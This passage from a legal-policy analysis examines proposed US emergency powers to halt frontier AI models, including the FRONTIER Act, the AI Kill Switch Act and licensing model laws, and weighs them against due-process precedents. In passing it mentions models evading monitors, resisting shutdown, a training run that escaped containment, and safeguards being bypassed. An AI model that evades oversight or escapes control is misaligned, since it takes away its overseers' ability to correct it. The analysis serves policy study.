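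The June case fits even less well, so Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but there was no public sign that the model had resisted shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused mass harm.

### What a company must do after an order

Any action Homeland Security orders must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company could use this rule to contest a full shutdown if suspending a few accounts would have contained the problem. The rule is harder to apply when a small incident reveals a large danger. If a model evades a monitor but does no damage, the company will argue that little happened, and the government will argue that the evasion itself makes the incident serious.

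Despite the bill's name, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did). Lieu's office says the purpose is to learn from failures. Keeping the weights and telemetry also protects the evidence and lets the company restore the model if the order was a mistake. A careful order would also specify how the company must secure the weights.

The company must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement, although OpenAI's September pause showed that outsiders can learn of a restart late.

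Defying an emergency order carries a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. There are no criminal penalties. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception covers the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency could claim it. That could considerably weaken the power. The bill lets the company seek reconsideration and court review, but sets no expiration date for an order.

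### Whether the Kill Switch Act reaches training

The bill does not mention stopping a training run. It lists stopping inference, cutting off access and shutting down the system, and its heading refers to "deployment corrections". But an order "may include" those actions, which suggests that others are possible, and "shut down such technology" could cover a model still in training if the computing used so far has cost more than $100 million.

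An order to stop inference could halt reinforcement learning, but pretraining could continue. An order to stop pretraining would have to rely on the bill's general wording, even though the bill focuses fairly clearly on deployment, and a developer would have a good chance of defeating the order.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. The definition of a covered company refers to a system the company operates and to making "such technology" available to others. If "such technology" means that same system, the bill does not cover an unreleased model. If it means any system of that kind, a company that sells one large model is covered for its unreleased ones too. Under either reading, the bill does not cover a laboratory that offers nothing to outsiders.

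### A dangerous evaluation before anything has happened

Suppose a developer's evaluation finds that an unreleased model gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, well beyond what is publicly available. Nobody has misused the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could probably act. The bill lists this kind of help, and more than 50 deaths would be foreseeable if the wrong person obtained it. The dispute would be over whether the risk is imminent. If the company plans to release the model next week, the risk is impending on almost any reading. If it has no plans to release the model, the Secretary would have to rely on the present risk of theft or misuse by staff, which requires the broader reading. The Secretary could bar release and limit internal use to a secure team working on safeguards. With no attack under way, the Secretary would find it hard to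 justify skipping notice.

Commerce would first have to learn of the result. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an outside verifier. The verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Developers in the next tier would send Commerce a summary of their internal-use risks, normally every three months. A test result alone would not be a reportable incident, so Commerce might hear nothing from a smaller developer until release.

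Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not act yet, however alarming the result, because the finding came from structured testing and no covered incident has occurred. If the company released the model and someone used it to kill 10 people, the Secretary could order a shutdown.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they would also conflict. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8, so the exclusivity clause would stop Homeland Security from acting on the basis of imminent catastrophic risk. The department could still argue that it was responding to a past incident. A one-line cross-reference would fix the conflict.

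### Arguments for and against the bills

Supporters of a dedicated power cite the government's actions in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticised the use of laws not designed for frontier AI, "with no due process for the affected company", even if the restriction was justified. Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, an earlier and broader draft from Obernolte and Trahan. The argument applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, whose section 8 supplies the missing procedure. Bullock also noted that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns, which is a reason to doubt that Commerce would readily use such a power.

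Backers of the Kill Switch Act argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared them to brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is evidence for the engineering duty, the less contested part of the bill, but little evidence for when officials should be able to use the capability.

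Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the bill requires an incident and a proportionate response. But officials would still have a good deal of discretion, because the bill's definition of lost control could cover minor misbehaviour and it sets no expiry date.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) used the June shutdown to argue for intermediate options. Both bills include such options, with partial orders in one and graduated responses in the other.

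Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of the opposition has been about state law rather than emergency orders. Bullock thought the earlier draft's sweeping limits on state AI laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act narrowed those limits, but Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

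### Status in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a September committee session to amend the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal standard. No bill text had followed by the end of the month.

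The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. He was also preparing a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure for release by the end of the year, according to Saxena's *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (2026).

It is unconfirmed whether a third bill, the American AI Security Act, contains a halt power. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the bill was introduced on September 18 and would impose mandatory requirements. Such requirements do not by themselves let an official stop a model, so anyone citing the bill as a source of emergency power should check its text first.

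These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them in a Democratic-controlled House. Lieu, who will chair the Democratic caucus, expects more votes on AI legislation there.

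## Emergency powers in model legislation and licensing proposals

The two House bills would give officials an emergency power over an industry that needs no licence. Some other proposals would require developers of the most capable models to get a permit first, and would let the government stop them in an emergency. The most detailed are two model laws, which are complete draft statutes for legislators to adopt, written by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP described the later draft as a template and invited congressional offices to use a single part of it if they preferred. CAIP has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work, but drafters can still use the text.

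### The 2024 draft

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. CAIP said in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the agency would have emergency powers against "imminent AI threats". CAIP argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risk, so the government must be ready to step in quickly.

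Under CAIP's bill, the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, and anything longer would need Congress, according to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The administrator could also act alone for a shorter time, but the length is disputed. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval. Green-Lowe is the better guide to what CAIP intended, since his organisation wrote the bill, but he did not deny that one official could act alone. Two months is still longer than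 the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order.

After a presidential declaration, the government could do any of the following, in Mowshowitz's summary:

- suspend permits
- stop activities related to frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights
- limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium

It could also take any other action consistent with the statute that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk". In the summary, only this last power includes the word "imminent". If the bill doesn't require imminence for the other powers, the President could suspend permits over a danger years away.

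The powers over hardware go well beyond those in the House bills. According to Chilson, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software during a declared emergency. Guards could enforce this by "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment" and removing unauthorised people, and the administrator could call on the FBI and federal marshals. The bill would also set up a registry of high-performance AI chips, which would help officials locate the hardware.

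Physical control is useful against a developer that ignores an order. Seizing weights would also deal with a model that its developer has stopped using but still stores, a case the FRONTIER Act may not cover. Destroying weights is much harder to justify than seizing them, because officials can return seized weights after a mistake but cannot restore an erased file if it was the only copy. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to preserve the weights, and a drafter who borrows CAIP's seizure clause should probably add the same rule.

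Anyone who ignored an emergency order and did not take the steps within their power to comply would commit a felony. Mowshowitz gives the penalty as 10 to 25 years in prison, compared with a maximum of 10 years under the FRONTIER Act.

A developer refused a permit could appeal to a board within the agency, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson describes a comparable route for contesting an emergency order. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, noticed that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to challenge an administrator for not being cautious enough.

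### How the emergency power fits the permits

The 2024 draft sorts AI systems by level of concern. A system is high-concern if it has a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it is at or very near the frontier. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, each covering one cluster of chips or one model. In an emergency, the government could therefore suspend a deployment permit and let training continue, or the reverse.

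The agency would also have a file on each system. It would score a training application on how well the developer had specified the model's maximum intended capabilities, explained why they were safe and predicted how they would develop. The developer would also get credit for planning how to handle surprises, including by halting training completely and notifying the government. A deployment application would cover how the company would monitor the system and shut it down.

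If a model turned out, halfway through training, to be far better at hacking than its developer predicted, the agency would already have the prediction, the compute budget and the company's plan for halting from the permit application. It would only have to confirm the new result and decide whether the plan was good enough. An agency without a permit application would have to request this information during the emergency, from a company with reasons to answer slowly. Officials who had read an application might also have known, before they wrote the June 2026 order, that Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality.

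The draft also requires developers to halt training in some cases where there is no emergency. Developers of medium-concern systems would have to test them every month. If a system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to report the result and stop training. The system would then count as high-concern and need permits.

A permit file has limits as evidence. It records what the developer expected, so an official would still need current logs to learn what a model did recently. An agency that approved a model may also be slow to admit that it was wrong. And there is no file for a developer that never applied. Mowshowitz points out that the draft makes it a misdemeanour to improve a frontier model without a permit, but a felony to train one after the agency has refused. A developer that expects a refusal would therefore risk less by not applying, which would leave the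 agency knowing least about that developer.

The FRONTIER Act would provide some of the same benefit without permits. The outside verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire would have access to unredacted safety records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the verifiers would hold that evidence, and the Secretary would depend on them to report any danger.

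### What changed in the 2025 draft

CAIP's second model law, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, kept both the permits and the emergency powers. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said the act would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses. The 2024 draft had no spending threshold. It treated any system trained with at least 10^24 computing operations as medium-concern or higher, and its definition of high concern included dangerous capabilities. A model with a dangerous capability from a developer below the $1 billion threshold could therefore have needed permits under the 2024 draft but not under the 2025 act. If the exemption also applies to the emergency powers, officials could not use them against that model either.

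The 2024 and 2025 drafts would also draw their evidence from different sources. In the 2024 draft, panels of three agency judges would decide applications with help from private technical evaluators. In the 2025 draft, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm its safeguards before it could get a deployment permit. The new agency, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could require more safeguards. An audit tied to deployment would be less useful in an emergency during training, because the auditors may not have started work.

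The 2025 draft also has "provisions for compensating innocent parties" in an emergency. CAIP's announcement of the 2024 draft does not mention compensation. The 2025 announcement does not define an innocent party, though some cases are clear. If officials closed a data centre to stop one developer, its other customers would lose their computing through no fault of their own. A developer whose model turned out to be harmless would also want compensation. It is less clear whether a developer that followed every rule is innocent if its model was dangerous anyway. Anyone who borrows the clause should settle these cases in the text, because officials may hesitate to issue an order if they expect a large compensation bill for a mistaken one.

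### Gladstone AI's action plan

CAIP built on earlier work. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), an earlier posting of the first draft, says the bill corresponds to one part of a 284-page plan by the firm Gladstone AI. Gladstone's *AI Action Plan* (2024) recommends several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one would not be disastrous. It argues that the risks of advanced AI are severe, uncertain and irreversible, and therefore call for a wide margin of safety.

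Line of Effort 4, the part that CAIP turned into a bill, proposes an AI agency that can make rules and issue licences. DailyAI quotes it as also proposing "emergency powers to enable rapid response to fast-moving threats". The quoted phrase includes a purpose but no trigger, time limit or route of appeal.

One of the plan's authors defended this kind of open-endedness in a reply to *On the Gladstone Report*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, writing that all the numerical thresholds in the plan were examples and that the regulator needed fairly broad flexibility because the field was changing so fast. That argument is reasonable for computing thresholds, which do go out of date, but weaker for leaving the limits of an emergency power open, since a deadline for a hearing doesn't depend on how fast chips improve.

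### A 72-hour order without a licence

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, proposes a more tightly limited design without permits. A standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices. The examiners would have to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the developer's safety framework addressed. Their finding could support an emergency order. The examinations would give the government much of the evidence that a licensing agency would have.

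The statute would give the power only to senior officials in named offices, who would take advice from their technical staff. They could halt development, internal use or release, order specific fixes, or recall a deployed model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, which ARI does not specify. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

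ARI's order is as fast as CAIP's, but the government has to defend it in court within days, and the developer doesn't have to sue first. The main drawback is that officials would have to prepare their case while still dealing with the emergency.

ARI's blueprint also says that further development or deployment should stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, but it does not apply the 72-hour limit or the evidence standard to this halt. An official with a weak case could start a dispute over safeguards and avoid the court altogether, so a statute based on the blueprint should put a deadline on both kinds of halt.

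### Criticism of the CAIP drafts and the risk of abuse

Chilson called the emergency powers in the 2024 draft "dictatorial". Green-Lowe replied in a letter that corrected the time limit and said the bill covered only the most advanced and dangerous systems and explicitly exempted weather forecasting models. Mowshowitz read the bill as letting weather models use a fast-track application of under two pages, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption. Green-Lowe's letter did not address the clauses on guards and seizure.

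The draft bill would tell a judge who found part of it unconstitutional to amend that part rather than strike it in a way that left the law ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought the instruction was good law, though its wording might need work. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, the LessWrong copy of the post, complained of a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten its rules freely but would have to make findings before loosening them. The commenter also counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and thought that so many gave the bill too many ways to fail, which is a good reason to borrow the emergency clauses separately.

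Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but defended this one. He asked what a President who believes that an AI project is an imminent threat should do except stop it. He argued that the government already has this ability in practice, and that using it under another name is worse. Later events support his argument. Commerce had to use an export statute for the June order, and in August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

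This is a strong argument for having a statute, but it doesn't show that CAIP's limits are adequate. Those limits mostly concern time and personnel. The declaration would expire after a year, and the agency's senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Neither Mowshowitz nor Chilson reports a rule requiring emergency measures to be the mildest that would work or to treat similar companies alike. A President could declare an emergency over a real danger, suspend one disfavoured company's permits and leave its rivals running. A year is long enough to ruin that company's product, so the expiry date would do little to protect it.

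The permits may be easier to abuse than the emergency power. The agency would score applicants partly on their "reputation", and Mowshowitz worried that officials could use this discretion to refuse a company they disliked, such as one of Elon Musk's. They could do this quietly, without declaring an emergency. To prevent favouritism, a licensing law would therefore need fixed criteria for granting and suspending permits as well as limits on the emergency power.

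The table compares the four designs. A dash means that the published descriptions discussed above do not specify the point.

| Design | Trigger | Decision-maker | Duration | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, 2024 draft | AI-related national security risk | President, or the administrator alone for a shorter period | Up to one year, then Congress. Administrator alone: two months (Green-Lowe) or six (Chilson) | Appeal board and courts for permits; — for emergency orders | — |
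| CAIP, 2025 draft | "AI emergency" | — | — | — | For "innocent parties" |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | "Fast-moving threats" | — | — | — | — |
| ARI, 2026 | Present or imminent severe harm | Senior officials named in statute | 72 hours, longer if the government petitions a court | Expedited court ruling, then appeal | — |

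## When US courts allow action before a hearing

Any emergency halt order would have to satisfy due process, which usually requires a hearing before the government acts. The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions for more than a century, mostly to protect public health and safety. No court has yet applied these exceptions to an AI model, so both sides would have to argue from cases about food, vitamins, mines and houses.

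### Poultry, vitamins and coal mines

The oldest leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, city health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from the company's cold storage warehouse, saying the poultry had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy rotten food at once, without a hearing. The company insisted the poultry was wholesome and refused to hand it over. The inspectors then stopped the company's entire business and threatened to arrest anyone who moved goods in or out.

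The company argued that there was time for a hearing because the poultry would keep for three months in storage. The Court replied that guarding the barrels until a hearing would cost money and might not work. If a legislature could reasonably conclude that the danger was too urgent to wait for a hearing, courts would not review its choice to allow action without one.

The owner could still get a hearing afterwards by suing the inspectors for destroying the food. Their finding did not bind the owner, and they would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The Court also remarked that stopping the whole business over the barrels seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. A developer could cite that remark against an order that shut down all its models because of a danger in one.

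Four decades later, in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court approved the same approach for a product that nobody considered dangerous. The product was Nutrilite, a supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. An early version of its sales booklet claimed that it had cured or greatly helped dozens of ailments, from hay fever to deafness. Federal law allowed multiple seizures of a product if officials found, without a hearing, probable cause to believe that its labelling would materially mislead buyers. The government seized Nutrilite eleven times in about four months.

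The Court upheld the procedure because the distributor would get a full trial in the lawsuits that accompanied the seizures. It also held that a court could not review the finding of probable cause beforehand, since review would delay the protection Congress wanted.

*Ewing* supports a halt order less than it first appears to, because the officials' finding had no legal effect by itself. The Attorney General had to decide whether to sue, and each seizure came with a court case. Under either House bill, a cabinet secretary's order would bind the developer with no lawsuit pending.

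Justice Jackson's dissent is also useful to a developer who suspects an improper motive. Jackson noted that the lower court, after a long trial, had found no emergency and had found that the government brought so many cases at once to harass the company and damage its business before any of them could be tried. The majority did not discuss those findings, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a developer proves that an order was meant as punishment.

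The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), because it dealt with stopping an activity rather than seizing goods. In 1972 a dam holding back coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. Congress later required the Secretary of the Interior to close all or part of a surface mine immediately if an inspection revealed a violation that put the public in immediate danger. A federal trial court struck this power down because it thought the criteria were too subjective. It pointed to a company that had suffered significant losses and had succeeded in getting three closure orders overturned on appeal.

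The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. In its view, the overturned orders showed that the appeals worked. It judged the procedure by whether it could provide due process, even if inspectors sometimes made mistakes. The Court also found the mining law's definition of danger more specific than other standards it had upheld, such as whether someone was "unsafe or unfit to manage" a savings and loan association.

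A developer would therefore find it hard to get either House bill struck down as too vague before anyone had used it, but would have a better chance of challenging a particular order. In a footnote to *Hodel*, the Court said the result might be different if an agency's record showed "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action", though three overturned orders were far too few to show one.

The mining law had two features that a halt order might lack. Inspectors could close a mine only if the operator had violated the law or a permit, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company that had broken no rule. The mining law also gave operators prompt hearings after a closure, and the Court relied on those hearings when it upheld the law.

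### The tests from *Fuentes* and *Mathews*

In the 1970s the Court set out general tests. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) concerned laws in Florida and Pennsylvania that let a seller have goods repossessed by filing a claim and posting a bond. No official checked whether the claim was sound. Mrs Fuentes lost a stove and a stereo this way. By four votes to three, the Court held that buyers were entitled to a hearing first. It had allowed outright seizure without one, it said, only when three conditions were met:

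- the seizure was directly necessary to secure an important public interest
- there was a special need for very prompt action
- a government official, applying a narrowly drawn statute, had determined that the seizure was necessary and justified in that particular case

The Court's examples were tax collection, war, bank failures, misbranded drugs and contaminated food. Preventing a cyberattack or a pathogen release would easily count as an important public interest. The June 2026 order would have had more trouble meeting the third condition. Howard Lutnick was a responsible official, but he was using an export statute to deal with a safety flaw, and he gave no reasons, so a court could not tell what he had found necessary.

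Even a short order needs justification. The Court said in *Fuentes* that the Constitution draws no bright lines around "three-day, 10-day or 50-day" losses of property. ARI's proposed 72-hour order and the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order would both count as deprivations, although each order's length would affect how formal a hearing the developer could demand.

Two later cases refined the rule. In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana procedure for seizing goods from a buyer because a judge controlled it throughout. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), the Court protected a corporation's large bank account, holding that the rule was not limited to consumers' household goods. A developer's wealth therefore does not justify denying it a hearing.

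Courts now usually decide how much process is due by weighing three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of additional procedure

Eldridge was a disabled worker whose benefits the government had stopped without an oral hearing. The Court ruled against him, reasoning that he would receive back pay if he later won and that live testimony would add little because the decision depended mostly on medical reports. It gave limited weight to statistics on how often such decisions were reversed, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on how the parties counted.

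But before the payments stopped, the agency told Eldridge its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and let him answer in writing. Evidence about an AI model, like the evidence in his case, consists largely of documents, such as test results and logs, so the government could use *Mathews* to argue that an oral hearing would add little. The developer could accept that and still ask for what Eldridge got, a summary of the evidence and a short time to reply in writing. That request is difficult to refuse unless the harm could occur within hours.

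### Property that cannot flee

The main limit on government action before a hearing comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). In 1985, police in Hawaii found about 89 pounds of marijuana in Good's home. Four and a half years later, federal prosecutors obtained a warrant from a magistrate to seize the house, without notifying Good. He was renting it out by then, and the government directed his tenants to pay their $900 monthly rent to a federal marshal.

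Five of the nine justices held that the seizure violated due process. In a 1974 case, the Court had let the government seize a yacht without warning because the owner could otherwise have sailed it away. The five justices reasoned that a house, by contrast, cannot be moved or hidden. The government could have prevented a sale by filing a notice of the lawsuit, prevented damage with a restraining order, and used ordinary warrants against further crime. To skip notice, it had to show that such milder measures would not be enough. It also had to show that it needed the house before the hearing, whatever its reasons for wanting it eventually.

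A developer could compare a training run to the house, because the chips are in a known data centre and engineers can pause the run at its last checkpoint during the dispute. If the developer agrees to pause and lets an inspector verify it, the government has little reason to impose anything more before a hearing.

However, if the company refuses to stop the run at a checkpoint, training continues and the model may become more dangerous before the hearing ends. An order to hold the run resembles the restraining order that the Court suggested as a milder alternative to seizure. *Good* therefore gives some support to a brief hold without a prior hearing, although the Court had in mind an order that a judge would issue based on evidence in the particular case. The same reasoning weighs heavily against seizing or erasing the weights before a hearing.

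The government would reply that weights are more like the yacht, because someone could copy them to a server abroad during the hearing. It could also point out that Chicago's poultry would have kept for three months, and the Court still allowed inspectors to destroy it before a hearing. The 1993 decision did not overrule that case. The Court described seizures of contaminated food as examples of real urgency, and no one had claimed that Good's house was a health risk.

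The best comparison therefore depends on how much harm the stored checkpoint could do and how securely the company keeps it. For a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the government could ask who will guard it until the hearing, as the Court asked about the poultry. A developer with encrypted weights, few authorised staff and an outside monitor would have a good answer, but one that had recently suffered a theft would not.

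### How closely courts examine a claimed emergency

The Supreme Court has not settled how closely to review government action taken before a hearing. In 1908 it left the choice to act before a hearing largely to the legislature, but in 1993 it decided for itself whether the government needed to do so and found that it did not. Two federal appeals courts have adopted a fairly deferential test for officials who invoke an emergency power.

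In *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999), a city had demolished buildings as unsafe without first giving the owners a hearing. The Second Circuit stated that when competent evidence allows an official to reasonably believe there is an emergency, using the emergency procedure violates due process only if the decision was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judges were concerned that officials would delay if courts treated every good-faith mistake as a constitutional violation.

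The Third Circuit followed this approach in *Elsmere Park Club v. Town of Elsmere* (2008), ruling for a Delaware town that had condemned an apartment complex and made the tenants leave after inspectors found mould. The owner's failure to use the town's appeal procedure also hurt its claim that it had been denied a hearing. A developer should therefore file any administrative appeal that a halt statute provides, even if it is also preparing to sue.

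Under this test, a court would look at what the official knew when signing the order. A recent result from a competent evaluator would probably be enough, even if better tests later contradicted it. An unverified, third-hand report might not be. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that an evaluation of the risks preceded the June order, but in court the government would have to produce a record of it, in secret if necessary.

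An official should also record when the evidence arrived. If the agency had known of the danger for three weeks, it would struggle to explain why it could not have given the developer a day to respond.

Courts might not defer to officials in a case about AI. The two decisions bind federal courts only in their own circuits, which include New York and Delaware. Neither circuit covers San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, or Washington, where Legion LegalTech brought its June lawsuit. Both decisions also concerned local officials dealing with visible defects in buildings. A judge might demand more from a cabinet secretary whose order rests on a disputed forecast of what a model could do.

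### The rule on suspending licences

Companies that hold a licence have a separate protection under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend, withdraw or revoke a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

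The agency may skip the warning and the chance to comply if the violation was wilful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The second exception would cover most real emergencies. It removes only those two requirements, so the licence holder is still entitled to any later hearing that another statute or the Constitution guarantees.

The Act defines a licence as any form of agency permission, including a permit, an approval or a registration. The permits in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would ordinarily qualify as licences. An agency that suspended a deployment permit would have to warn the developer first, or explain why safety required acting without warning, unless Congress wrote a different rule into the licensing law.

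Section 558 gives AI developers little protection today, because they don't need a federal licence to train or release a model in the United States. It would not have helped Anthropic in June either. Lutnick's letter imposed a new licence requirement instead of suspending an existing licence, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from section 558.

The FRONTIER Act's notice rule would give developers without licences similar protection, with a narrower exception. The exception applies only to risks too imminent to allow notice, whereas section 558(c) makes an exception for the public "interest", which could cover almost anything.

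### A halted training run

Suppose Congress has passed a statute that lets the Secretary halt AI training before a hearing. Two months into a training run, a routine test shows that a company's model is far better at hacking than the company predicted. The Secretary orders the company to stop the run and keep the latest checkpoint, with a hearing to follow.

The private interest is substantial because a delay would cost the company money and give competitors time, and unlike Eldridge, the company might never recover those losses. But a short halt at a checkpoint would cost much less than destroying the model, so the government should explicitly require that the model be preserved.

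The risk of error is considerable if the finding rests on a single test. The test questions might have leaked into the training data, or the evaluator might have mistaken a practice exercise for a real attack. The company's engineers could spot such a mistake quickly, so even one day's notice is valuable.

The government's interest in acting before a hearing depends on what the model is doing. If the model is still in pretraining, the main dangers before the hearing are theft and some further gain in ability. The developer then has the better argument for being heard first, especially if it offers to pause voluntarily. The Secretary could give the developer a day to reply and require secure storage in the meantime.

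The government has a much stronger case if the model is in reinforcement learning and running code on machines that may have internet access. A run like the one that escaped at OpenAI in September would be over before any hearing, and an official who halted it would, like the mining inspector in *Hodel*, be stopping a dangerous activity already in progress. The developer's best argument would then be for a narrower order, and it could offer to cut off the tools and network access while continuing work that doesn't use them.

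### A withdrawn public model

Suppose millions of people are using a hosted model when outside researchers find a way past its safeguards. The Secretary concludes that users can now get practical help with attacks on hospitals and orders the company to take the model offline at once.

The company would lose more than in the training case. It would lose revenue every day, and customers who moved to a rival might not come back. Winning later would not undo these losses. In *Good*, the Court recognised that a ruling months after a seizure cannot cure the temporary loss that an earlier hearing might have prevented.

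The government would still have its best precedents here. It would be stopping the distribution of a product it believed dangerous, as inspectors did in Chicago. Any user could exploit the flaw before a hearing, and a company would struggle to persuade a judge that the public should bear that risk for two weeks.

The developer's better arguments would concern the risk of error and the breadth of the order. In June, a written exchange lasting a few hours would have let Anthropic make its point about rival models' abilities to the official who signed the order. The company could also propose blocking the technique, suspending the accounts that had used it, or disabling the model's coding tools. In *Good*, the Court required the government to show that milder measures would not work, and the developer would ask for the same showing. It could not count on getting it, because *Good* was about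 forfeiting a house and the Court did not impose such a requirement on the mine closures it upheld in *Hodel*.

The third *Mathews* factor, the government's interest, also does not weigh entirely in favor of a halt order. The Court counted burdens on society as part of the public interest, and a halt would take the model away from attackers but also from security teams that use it to protect hospitals. A judge could consider the security teams' loss, particularly if attackers had a good substitute and defenders did not.

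### Where no precedent fits

The food and mining cases involved conditions that inspectors could examine directly. A dangerous AI capability is harder to assess because whether it leads to harm may depend on a third party's plans, other safeguards, and whether that person could get the same help elsewhere. The courts in these cases did not specify how likely such misuse must be before an official can act without a hearing. Destroying rotten poultry ensures that nobody eats it, but withdrawing a model may achieve little if equally capable ones remain available. That makes it harder to show that an order is "directly necessary", as *Fuentes* requires.

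The cases also offer little guidance on the FRONTIER Act's default rule that an order extends to later models trained in substantial part on the halted one. Nobody could have inspected those models when the Secretary signed the order. A later model might have the same dangerous ability, or the developer might have removed it. The order would be easier to defend in court if it gave the company a hearing on each new model before the halt applied to it, unless that model posed its own emergency.

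In *Ewing*, the Court said a hearing at some later stage is sufficient "where only property rights are concerned". If a model's answers count as protected speech, the government could not rely on that statement alone to delay the hearing.

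## How safety statutes define an imminent hazard

The due process cases let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, but largely leave legislatures to define what counts as an emergency. US safety laws often treat a hazard as imminent if serious harm is likely to occur before the ordinary procedure could be completed.

When a statute calls a hazard imminent if harm is likely before ordinary proceedings could finish, imminence depends partly on how long those proceedings take. A harm likely within a year is imminent if the agency needs 18 months to withdraw a product, but if the agency needs only 30 days, there is time for a hearing first. No federal law sets an ordinary procedure for withdrawing an AI model, so officials have no timeline to compare the harm with. A drafter has to create an ordinary procedure along with the emergency one, or use a different test.

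### The pesticide law's two steps

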